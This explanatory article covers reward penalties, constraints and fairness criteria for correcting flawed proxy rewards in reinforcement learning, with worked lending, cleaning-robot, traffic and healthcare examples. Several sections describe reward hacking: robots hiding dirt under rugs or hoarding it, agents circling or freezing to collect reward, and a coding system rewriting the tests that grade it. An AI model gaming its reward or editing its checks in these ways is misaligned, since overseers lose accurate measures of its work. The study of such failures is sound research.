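# Fairness and Constraint Penalties for Correcting a Flawed Reward

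## Proxy rewards, penalties and weights

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many rounds shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. A penalty is a number that designers subtract from the reward to account for something they care about that the reward leaves out, such as treating two groups of people equally or avoiding a dangerous act. Designers use penalties in lending models, robots and language models, and the mathematics is much the same in all three.

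### A lender paid for repaid loans

Suppose a bank lets a learning system decide loan applications. The system's policy is its rule for acting, which here means approving or refusing an applicant based on their file, possibly with some probability of each. The reward is the score for one step. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use the example of a bank that gains $300 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $700 on each default. A loan is then worth making when the chance of repayment is above 70%, because at 70% the expected gain (0.7 × $300) equals the expected loss (0.3 × $700).

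The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Because returns vary by chance, training aims to maximize the average return of a policy π, written J(π). The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward and the discount.

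Wattenberg and colleagues simulated two groups of loan applicants, blue and orange, who were equally likely to repay but had different distributions of credit scores. The cut-offs that earned the most money held blue applicants to a higher standard than orange ones. No one had programmed this difference, but the reward was based on money earned and included no penalty for treating the groups differently.

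The true objective is everything the designers want from the system. It is usually too costly or too vague to measure at every training step, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable substitute such as profit. Reward hacking happens when the system raises the proxy reward in ways that fail to improve the true objective or make it worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second plan is truly worth twice as much. Omitting a room does not always cause such a reversal.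 A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order of two plans.

That tolerance disappears when policies may randomise freely. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because average return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some change of policy always raises one and lowers the other. They acknowledge that the definition is strict, since training may never produce that change. But it often does, and they cite Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. In some experiments the proxy and the true reward rose together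 at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Subtracting a charge

The penalised reward is

r' = r − λc

Here r is the proxy reward for a step. The cost signal c measures what the designers object to, and is zero when that is absent. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that converts cost into reward. For example, if r is in dollars and c is in percentage points, λ is in dollars per percentage point. Training then maximises the return computed from r' instead of r.

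Suppose the cleaning robot's designers keep the attic-only reward but subtract λ for each of the other two rooms left dirty. Cleaning only the attic now scores 1 − 2λ, and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. If λ is 0.3, cleaning only the attic still scores higher, 0.4 to 0, so the penalty doesn't fix the problem it was added for. When λ is 0.5, the two plans tie, and at that value or any higher one, the penalised reward and the true reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

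This case is very favorable because the cost c is exactly what the proxy omitted. Usually c is itself a rough measurement. Since r' is also a reward function, the result of Skalse and colleagues applies to it as much as to r. Unless the penalty fully restores the true ranking, some exploitable disagreement with it remains.

### Why a penalty must change the best policy

Designers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never reach it, so designers add small rewards for progress along the way. These can teach the wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example, from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the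 progress reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Assign every state s a number φ(s), its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. When the system moves from s to s', add

γφ(s') − φ(s)

to the reward. The best policy under the new reward is then the best policy under the old one.

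*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. The first step adds γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁), which becomes γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁) after discounting by γ. The two γφ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same cancellation at every later step leaves γ^Tφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their order doesn't change. (For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma adds, the potential of the final state must not depend on what the system did; the usual choice is zero.) A system rewarded this way for riding a bicycle can still earn reward for each stretch towards the goal, but it loses that reward on the stretch away, so it gains nothing by circling.

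Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change of this kind may make a worse policy look best, except multiplying the reward by a positive factor.

A penalty against exploitation is deliberately not potential-based, because it is meant to change which policy is optimal. The exploit is optimal under the current reward, and if −λc could be written as a difference of potentials, the exploit would remain optimal however large λ became. But without the potential-based form, no general theorem guarantees that the rest of the system's behaviour is preserved. Depending on c and λ, the penalty may remove the exploit, miss it, or remove both the exploit and useful behaviour.

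### A price or a limit

Subtracting λc from the proxy reward lets the system incur any amount of the cost c, provided the proxy reward rises enough to offset the penalty. Many requirements do not allow this trade-off. When a regulator caps the gap between two groups' approval rates, the cap applies however high the reward is.

The formal model for a cap is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an ordinary decision process with one or more added cost signals, each with its own threshold d. The task is to find the policy with the highest average return, J(π), among those whose average total cost, J_c(π), is at most d.

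The penalty weight λ and the constraint limit d are closely related. A standard method for solving the constrained problem subtracts λ(J_c(π) − d) from the return. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy and doesn't affect their ranking, so the problem becomes an ordinary decision process with reward r − λc. Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. Designers can set λ by hand, or let training raise it while J_c(π) exceeds d and lower it when J_c(π) is below d, in which case λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

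So it is tempting to think that for every limit there is a price that does the same job. There often isn't. Suppose the bank picks one of three lending rules each month, with the month's profit as the reward and the gap in approval rates between two groups as the cost:

- The profit rule earns $100,000 with a gap of 20 points.
- The compromise rule earns $96,000 with a gap of 6 points.
- The equal-rate rule earns $80,000 with no gap.

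The profit rule scores highest when the penalty is below about $286 per point of gap, the compromise rule when it is between $286 and about $2,667, and the equal-rate rule when it is higher. Suppose the designers require an average gap of at most 3 points. The best policy then uses the compromise rule in half the months and the equal-rate rule in the other half, for an average profit of $88,000. No penalty makes this policy the only highest-scoring one. Just below $2,667 the highest-scoring rule has a gap of 6 points, and just above it the gap is 0. At the exact penalty where the two rules tie, every mixture of them ties as well, so the score does not steer training toward an even split.

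*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. Even if a designer knew the ideal multipliers and fixed the reward's weights at those values, optimising that reward would not typically solve the constrained problem, unless a threshold was so extreme that one of the rewards dominated. This is because an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a constrained one may need randomisation. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues construct a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards yields the desired policy. They address this by including the current multipliers in what the policy observes, so that it can act differently as the multipliers change.

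A limit on the average still allows large individual violations. The bank in the example above satisfies a 3-point limit while showing a 6-point gap every other month. For cases where even one violation is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car getting too close to an obstacle, Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter constraint that must hold at every step. Learning under this constraint is harder, and engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

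Fixed penalties can still be a reasonable choice. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints in deep learning, concedes that fixed penalties leave the standard training pipeline intact and often give a serviceable baseline, and that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data. Its objection, which seems right, is that convenience is a poor reason to turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. A penalty directly expresses an exchange rate, such as dollars of fuel per hour of delay. If the designers have a limit in mind instead, they should write it down, even if they end up enforcing it with a penalty.

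### Three definitions of equal treatment

"Equal treatment" has to become a number before anyone can charge for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out three criteria, and for a lender they come to this:

- Demographic parity: each group receives loans at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, each group receives loans at the same rate.
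- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and among people who would default, each group also receives loans at the same rate.

The following invented counts satisfy one of these and break the other two.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and get a loan | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, and get a loan | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
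| All loans | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |

Applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of getting a loan in either group, so the policy satisfies equal opportunity. It violates demographic parity because the groups' overall lending rates differ by 30 percentage points. It also violates equalized odds, because applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in the other group. If the penalty is λ times the gap in overall lending rates, it is 30λ for this policy. If it is λ times the gap among applicants who would repay, it is zero.

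Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is a poor choice for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect decisions. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and would still fail the test. To reach 50 loans in group B while leaving group A unchanged, the bank in the table would have to make 30 more loans, but only 4 creditworthy applicants in group B still lack one. At least 26 of the new loans would end in default, for a net loss of at least $17,000 at the prices above.

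Equal opportunity requires the bank to know who would have repaid, but the bank never observes that for the people it refuses.

### Proxy return, cost and true return

Three numbers measure a penalty's effect. The proxy return is the total of r, excluding the penalty. The cost is the total of c. The true return is how well the policy does on the true objective, measured in a way that training did not use. A fall in the proxy return is a proxy loss, and a fall in the true return is a true loss.

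The reported loss from a fairness constraint is very often a loss on the proxy reward. *Equality of opportunity in supervised learning* (2018), a blog summary of the paper of the same title by Hardt and colleagues, gives a typical lending example in which equal opportunity keeps 92.8% of the maximum profit, much more than demographic parity does. The ordering depends on the data, and in a simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, equal opportunity earned slightly less than demographic parity. The missing 7.2% is a real loss to a bank that wants only profit. If the bank's true objective also includes fair access to credit, the profit figure does not show whether the constraint left the bank better or worse off by that objective. Under some conditions, a fairness constraint even raises accuracy on the true target.

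The loss in proxy return reveals little about whether a penalty helped. Suppose that on a busy day the robot has time to clean either the attic or both the bedroom and the kitchen. With a reward only for the attic, it cleans the attic, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A large enough penalty for neglecting the other rooms makes it clean the bedroom and kitchen instead, so its proxy return falls to 0 and its true return rises to 2. A heavy penalty for noise keeps an identical robot in its dock all day, and both returns fall to 0. Both penalties eliminate the behavior they target and the entire proxy return, so someone has to count the clean rooms to find out which one helped.

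## Deciding what to penalise

Before anyone chooses a weight, someone has to find where the proxy reward and the true objective come apart, and whether a measurable cost can close the gap. In the ideal case this is just arithmetic. Suppose that

proxy = true + error

and that the cost signal equals the error. Subtracting the cost with a weight of 1 then leaves the true objective.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a version of this for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. The score is

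r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the answer truly is, s is a spurious feature that raters favoured, such as length, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the score r tracks q. Subtracting (1 − α)s from r leaves αq, which ranks answers exactly as q does. To do this, the designers must be able to measure s and must know α. If they leave s in, training can backfire. In a small example constructed in the paper, training on r lowers the rate of acceptable answers, even though r looked like a good predictor of them.

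### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) introduces a small world where the ideal case holds exactly. CleaningGridWorld is a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. A robot has 40 steps, and at each one it can move to a neighbouring cell, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. It can carry only one unit of vacuumed dirt, which it has to take to the bin before it can pick up another.

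The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, and the robot earns any rise in that count. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can therefore earn proxy reward without cleaning properly, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. Delivery earns no proxy reward because the count already rose at pickup.

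Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The sensor count barely distinguished them, averaging 24.0 for the policy that covered dirt and 23.9 for the honest one. But the policy that covered dirt delivered nothing, while the honest one delivered an average of 3.6 of the four units.

The cost signal charges 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 at the end of the episode if it is still carrying some. Osei proves that in every episode

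proxy total = true total + cost total

where the proxy total is the rise in the sensor's count. The proof follows each unit of dirt to its end:

| What the robot does with the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row the first number is the sum of the other two, so the totals over all the dirt obey the same rule. (Dirt that the robot never touches adds zero to every column.)

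It follows that the penalised total, proxy − λ × cost, equals true + (1 − λ) × cost. Covering a unit of dirt therefore has a net payoff of 1 − λ:

- At λ = 0 the payoff is +1, as much as for a delivery, and it takes a single action.
- At λ = 1 the payoff is 0, the same as leaving the dirt alone. The penalised total now equals the true total.
- At λ = 2 the payoff is −1, so covering dirt is worse than ignoring it.

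Osei trained with λ = 2, more than the identity requires. Suppose the robot is far from the bin and may run out of time. Under the true reward, a failed delivery is no worse than no attempt, so the robot should try. At λ = 2, success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1, so trying increases the expected reward only if the chance of success is above one half.

These sums ignore discounting, which has the opposite effect. The penalty for undelivered dirt applies only at the last step. With Osei's discount of 0.95 per step, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away is worth about 0.98 at pickup, so the robot still gains a small net reward from dirt it picks up that early and never delivers. The same penalty weight punishes covering dirt too much and hoarding it too little.

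The identity also guarantees that if training enforces a hard cap K on the cost in each episode, then true ≥ proxy − K in every episode, not just on average. With K = 1, a rise of 3 in the sensor's count means at least two units reached the bin. The guarantee is only relative to the proxy, so a robot that never moves satisfies it, with true and proxy rewards both zero. Osei suggests enforcing the cap by blocking actions or ending the episode early, but did not train such an agent. Ending early would not help with hoarded dirt, which becomes a cost when the episode ends.

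### What the penalty achieved

The learning agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future return of each available action. Without the penalty, its final policy covered two units of dirt and delivered none. With the penalty at λ = 2, it covered none and delivered two of the four units. The sensor's final count was 23 in both cases, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen no difference.

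Some of the reported figures conflict. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells (25 minus four dirty ones and the bin), so a final count of 23 is a rise of 3. When checking the identity, Osei reports a rise of 3 for the penalised agent but 2 for the unpenalised one. Both agents used the same layout, so one of the unpenalised agent's figures must be wrong. The penalised agent also has a cost total of 1 with no covering, so it finished still holding undelivered dirt, although Osei writes in the discussion that its policy doesn't do this.

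A bigger problem is that the experiment does not isolate the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the other agent, and also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. Osei tried one weight on one layout and reports one run of each final policy.

It is unclear whether the unpenalised agent also had these demonstrations. Osei introduces them as part of the fix, and describes the unpenalised agent as learning only from the proxy and a bonus for approaching its next target. But the table of settings, which covers both agents "except where noted", lists the demonstrations without noting an exception.

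In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. If that version still applied the penalty, as seems likely, then the penalty alone was not enough. Removing the incentive to cover does not teach a robot the long sequence of moves that ends at the bin. Separating the effects of the penalty and the demonstrations would require training one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations.

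### Why the exact error is rarely available

Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training. That is formally correct, but a designer who can log every covered cell and every undelivered load can compute the deliveries by subtraction. At λ = 1, the proxy reward and the penalty add up to the true total. In the ideal case, then, anyone who can measure both the proxy and its exact error already has the true objective and could reward it directly.

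Penalties are more useful when the designers cannot measure success but can recognise some ways of faking it. The penalty must then use information that the proxy lacks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this missing information in language models to compression, in which an evaluator gives the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. They sort exploits by where they occur, and each location requires a different kind of check. A word count is enough to penalise padding, which is a surface feature. Penalising bogus reasoning behind a correct answer requires someone to check the reasoning. Other exploits rely on the judge's blind spots, so penalising them requires a second judge with different ones. When a coding system can rewrite the tests that grade it, the designers need a log that it cannot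 edit.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that the penalised reward generally remains hackable when the cost signal is approximate. They proved that this is still true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that hardly randomise.

A finite list of policies does help, because they showed that for any such list with real differences in behaviour, some proxy differs from the true reward, still ranks some policies above others, and never reverses the true order. In a house where cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each room at 1 is crude but safe. If the kitchen is truly worth 3, the same proxy fails, because it prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) to cleaning the kitchen alone. So a rough penalty can be good enough when the system chooses among a few plans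 with well-separated values.

Some reversals that make a proxy hackable are of little concern. Skalse and colleagues give the example of excellent behaviour that training would probably never find because it earns little proxy reward.

### Three kinds of wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote the nine flawed proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. In the five cases of hacking already mentioned, true reward fell as the networks grew. They sort the flaws into three types, which differ in how likely a penalty is to work.

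In a misweighting, the proxy contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. For example, a traffic controller might pay too small a charge for lane changes. This is the easiest flaw to repair with a penalty. If each lane change truly deserves a charge of 5 and the proxy charges 1, a penalty with λ = 4 makes up the difference. Four of the nine proxies were misweighted, and only the one for lane changes did harm as networks grew. (A Riverraid proxy that undercharged for jerky movement did harm when training ran longer.)

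Pan and colleagues call a flaw ontological when the proxy uses different quantities from the true reward to capture the same idea. What to penalise then depends on whether the proxy omits something or measures the wrong thing. Their insulin proxy scored a patient's medical risk, while the true objective was the expected cost to a patient on a tight budget. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the safer plan cost more, at about $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. A dollar penalty for insulin use could correct this if the designers also expressed medical risk in dollars. A pandemic proxy that ignored the political damage from restrictions needs a term for that damage, if anyone can estimate it.

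In the traffic case, by contrast, it is better to reward short commutes directly than to add a penalty. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. A penalty for stopping would lead to the car creeping along instead.

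The remaining type is a flaw of scope, where the proxy measures the right thing in too few places. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, a controller can push congestion onto local streets. No value of λ helps if the cost signal is zero where the harm occurs. The city can penalise this congestion only once it measures traffic on the local streets, even if only by spot checks.

A penalty can also create a new flaw. One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally did well on both this proxy and the true reward, the game score. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

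These experiments also show why the gap is hard to find in advance. In most settings, Pan and colleagues measured a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward, yet hacking still occurred. A correlation measured on one set of policies may not hold for the policies that further training produces. In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so a designer studying a smaller network would have found no exploit to penalise. Partly for this reason, some language model developers add penalties during training as new exploits appear.

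### Replacing the target

Sometimes the proxy is wrong even when nothing exploits it. Many American health systems use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which learned to predict each patient's medical spending as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. This is prediction, not reinforcement learning, so the label (the quantity being predicted) serves as the proxy reward.

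The software treated the groups alike when judged on spending, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment was automatic, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Given the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to getting care and to unequal treatment by the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates Black patients' need. A standard validity check would not have caught this; *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that spending would have passed such a check as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

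A penalty on the gap in enrolment rates would have wrongly pushed the software to enrol fewer Black patients, because their enrolment rate was already the higher one. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues instead simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off to 46.5%.

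They also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The patients picked by the second model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first. This loss on the proxy is small compared with the change in who would get help.

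*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be wary of penalising gaps in rates. In its lung-cancer example, a scan does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 2%. In the paper's data, that includes 62% of White people, 74% of Black people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people. To scan 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people, so some of them would get scans likely to do them more harm than good. The cut-off for Black people would rise to about 2.6%, and some would lose scans they should have.

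Coots and colleagues think a biased label can be fixed by choosing a better one. A fairness constraint can sometimes offset the bias, but only under particular assumptions about how it arose. The new label needs the same scrutiny as the old one. They note that a diabetes model trained only on doctors' diagnoses would underestimate risk in groups that see doctors less often, and that using blood tests avoids this problem. A count of chronic conditions taken from medical records may have some of the same weakness as diagnoses.

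### Learning the rule from people who follow it

In other cases the designers know that people follow some rule but cannot write it down. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover the rule from examples of people's behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes this as using a known reward and recordings of an expert to find the constraint that the expert was obeying while maximising that reward.

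The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. Then it looks for the cost function c that best separates this policy π from the expert's policy π_E, by maximising

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J(π, c) is the average total of c under π. This gives a high cost to states that the learned policy visits and the expert avoids. Suppose couriers never cut through a certain park although it would save them time. A policy that maximises speed goes through the park, the method marks the park as costly, and the next policy goes around it. Honest cleaners never hide dirt under rugs, so in principle the same method could discover a charge for covering dirt.

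The method's weakness is that it assumes the reward is known and already includes everything else the experts care about, which is a strong assumption when the reward is known to be flawed. If the couriers avoid the park because they prefer to ride past the shops, the method will still infer a ban. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption and the common assumption that all the experts want the same thing. It sorts the recordings into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. If couriers who prefer fast routes and couriers who prefer scenic ones both avoid the park, a ban is a better explanation than taste.

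Recordings of careful people also contain few violations, or none. The method then has to infer from a behaviour's absence that it is forbidden. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem. A constraint inferred this way is best treated as a draft for the designers to inspect before they penalise violations of it.

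### A penalty or a new reward?

Four questions settle most cases.

A penalty is suitable if a higher proxy score would mean a better result once the system stopped exploiting the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. This is true in CleaningGridWorld, where a higher count would mean more deliveries if the robot stopped hiding and hoarding dirt. The hospital system needs a new target instead, because ranking patients by spending picks the wrong people even without an exploit.

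Designers can penalise a fault only if it can be observed during training. If it can't, they need a new measurement before they choose a penalty weight. If they can observe the true outcome itself, they should reward it.

The easiest way for an agent to bring its cost to zero may be to do nothing or to finish early. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that penalties can teach an agent to end the episode as soon as possible, and bonuses can teach it to prolong the episode. They recommend cost signals that equal 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then how often the behaviour occurs, so a designer can set a limit such as "at most 1% of the time". To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer sets the cost to 1 when the behaviour is absent.

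A proxy reward that needs several penalties may be easier to replace than to tune by hand. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal under up to three requirements: keep a marker in view, stay out of lava, and don't run out of energy. They tried seven weights for each penalty. With only the marker requirement, the agents met it at all seven weights, and many also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

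## When a fairness constraint raises true accuracy

When training data are biased, accuracy on those data is only a proxy for the true objective, accuracy on the real population. A constraint removes options, so it can never raise the best achievable score on the training data. But if those data misrepresent one group, the rule that fits them best may do poorly on the real population, and a constraint can exclude it. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from biased data with an equal-opportunity constraint yields exactly the rule that is most accurate on unbiased data.

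### Two ways to bias the records

Suppose a firm learns to screen job applicants from records of past applicants, each labelled suitable or unsuitable. The records are accurate for group A but biased for group B, a disadvantaged group that makes up a fraction r of all applicants.

The most accurate screening rule, written h*, accepts a fraction p of each group. We call the applicants it accepts strong and the others weak. The rule still misclassifies each applicant with probability η (eta), which is below 1/2. A strong applicant is therefore suitable with probability 1 − η, and a weak one with probability η.

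Blum and Stangl describe two kinds of bias:

- Under-representation: each suitable member of group B stays in the records with probability β (beta), and the others vanish from them. They may have had better options elsewhere, for example.
- Label bias: the records list each suitable member of group B as unsuitable with probability ν (nu), perhaps because a prejudiced manager wrote them.

A more general model combines the two and lets unsuitable members of group B go missing as well.

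The theorem needs strong assumptions. p and η must be the same in the two groups, which implies that the same share of each group is truly suitable (equal base rates). A suitable person's chance of going missing or being mislabelled can't depend on how strong their application is. The screening rule must be free to treat the groups differently, which an employer may not be allowed to do. Finally, the firm must have unlimited data and always find the best-scoring rule.

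### A worked case with 720 applicants

Let p = 1/2, r = 1/4, η = 1/3 and β = 1/3, with no label bias. Of 720 applicants, 540 are in group A and 180 are in group B. Half the applicants in each group have strong applications. Two-thirds of these applicants are suitable, compared with one-third of those with weak applications. Two-thirds of the suitable people in group B are missing from the records.

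| | Truly suitable | Truly unsuitable | Suitable people left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| Group A, weak | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Group B, strong | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Group B, weak | 30 | 60 | 10 |

All the unsuitable people remain, so the records cover 660 applicants.

Without a constraint, the firm makes whichever decision agrees with more of the records. In group A, it accepts strong applicants (180 suitable to 90 unsuitable) and refuses weak ones. In group B, unsuitable people now outnumber suitable ones 30 to 20 even among strong applicants, so the firm refuses everyone in that group.

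This rule violates equal opportunity because it accepts 180 of the 270 suitable people in group A and none in group B. The rule h* satisfies equal opportunity because, in the records, it accepts two-thirds of the suitable people in each group (20 of 30 in group B). Among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity, h* also agrees best with the records, for reasons explained next, so the constrained firm learns h*.

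| | Correct in the records | Correct in reality |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 360 + 90 = 450 of 660 (68.2%) | 360 + 90 = 450 of 720 (62.5%) |
| Equal opportunity | 360 + 80 = 440 of 660 (66.7%) | 360 + 120 = 480 of 720 (66.7%) |

In each sum, the first number is for group A and the second for group B. The fairness constraint lowered accuracy measured against the records by 1.5 points but raised true accuracy by 4.2 points.

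### Why the larger group pulls the smaller one right

Under equal opportunity, the firm can refuse all the suitable people in group B only if it also refuses all the suitable people in group A. Refusing B's strong applicants would gain 10 correct decisions in the records (30 − 20), but refusing A's would lose 90 (180 − 90), so the firm keeps accepting strong applicants in both groups. The constraint ties group B's treatment to that of group A, which has accurate records and more people.

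The recovery condition for under-representation is this comparison in symbols:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first term is what the firm would lose by refusing group A's strong applicants. The second is the same loss for group B's strong applicants, and it is negative when the biased records make refusing them look better. In the worked case the terms are 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and 1/4 × (2/9 − 1/3) = −1/36, and their sum is 2/9. Multiplying by the 360 strong applicants gives 80, the net number of correct decisions lost (90 − 10).

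To complete the proof, Blum and Stangl must rule out compromises. The firm could satisfy equal opportunity by accepting some weak applicants in place of strong ones, but it would then accept more unsuitable people for each suitable one. It could also accept only some of the strong applicants in each group, but the number of errors changes linearly between accepting all of them and accepting none, so one of those two extremes is always at least as good.

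If group B made up three-quarters of the applicants, with the same noise and bias, the two terms would cancel exactly. If group B were larger still, the best-scoring rule that satisfies equal opportunity would refuse everyone in both groups. The condition always holds when group B is less than half the population and η is below 1/3, however few of its suitable members remain in the records. If the bias is mild enough, the firm finds h* without the constraint. With η = 1/3, for example, this happens when β is above 1/2, because suitable people still outnumber unsuitable ones among B's strong applicants.

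### Where other criteria fail

A constraint can recover h* only if h* satisfies it on the biased data. h* satisfies equal opportunity under both kinds of bias, because equal opportunity applies only to people recorded as suitable, and the bias removes strong and weak applicants from that group in the same proportion.

Equalized odds also compares acceptance rates among people recorded as unsuitable. Under-representation doesn't affect these people, so equalized odds recovers h* under the same condition as equal opportunity. Label bias does affect them, because it adds suitable people who were mislabelled. Suppose no one in the example goes missing, but half of the suitable people in group B are recorded as unsuitable. Then h* accepts 60 of the 135 people recorded as unsuitable in group B (44%) and 90 of 270 in group A (33%). Equalized odds excludes h* because these rates differ, even though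 the difference comes entirely from the mislabelling.

Instead of imposing a constraint, the firm can reweight its data, giving extra weight to group B's suitable records until they make up the same share of group B as suitable records do of group A. Reweighting works for each bias separately, and the weight is 3 in both versions of the example. With under-representation, the weighted counts are then 60 suitable and 30 unsuitable for group B's strong applicants, and 30 suitable and 60 unsuitable for its weak ones, so the firm accepts the right people.

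Reweighting can fail when the biases combine. Suppose that 200 of 800 applicants in group B are suitable and h* makes no mistakes. The records lose two-thirds of the unsuitable applicants and mislabel half of the suitable ones, leaving 100 of 400 labelled suitable. This is 25%, the same as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. The labels of B's suitable applicants are split 100 to 100, so the firm has no reason to prefer accepting them to refusing them. If the records mislabel 60% of the suitable applicants instead, the firm refuses everyone in group B even after reweighting. Equal opportunity still recovers h* in that case unless group B is more than about five-sixths of the population.

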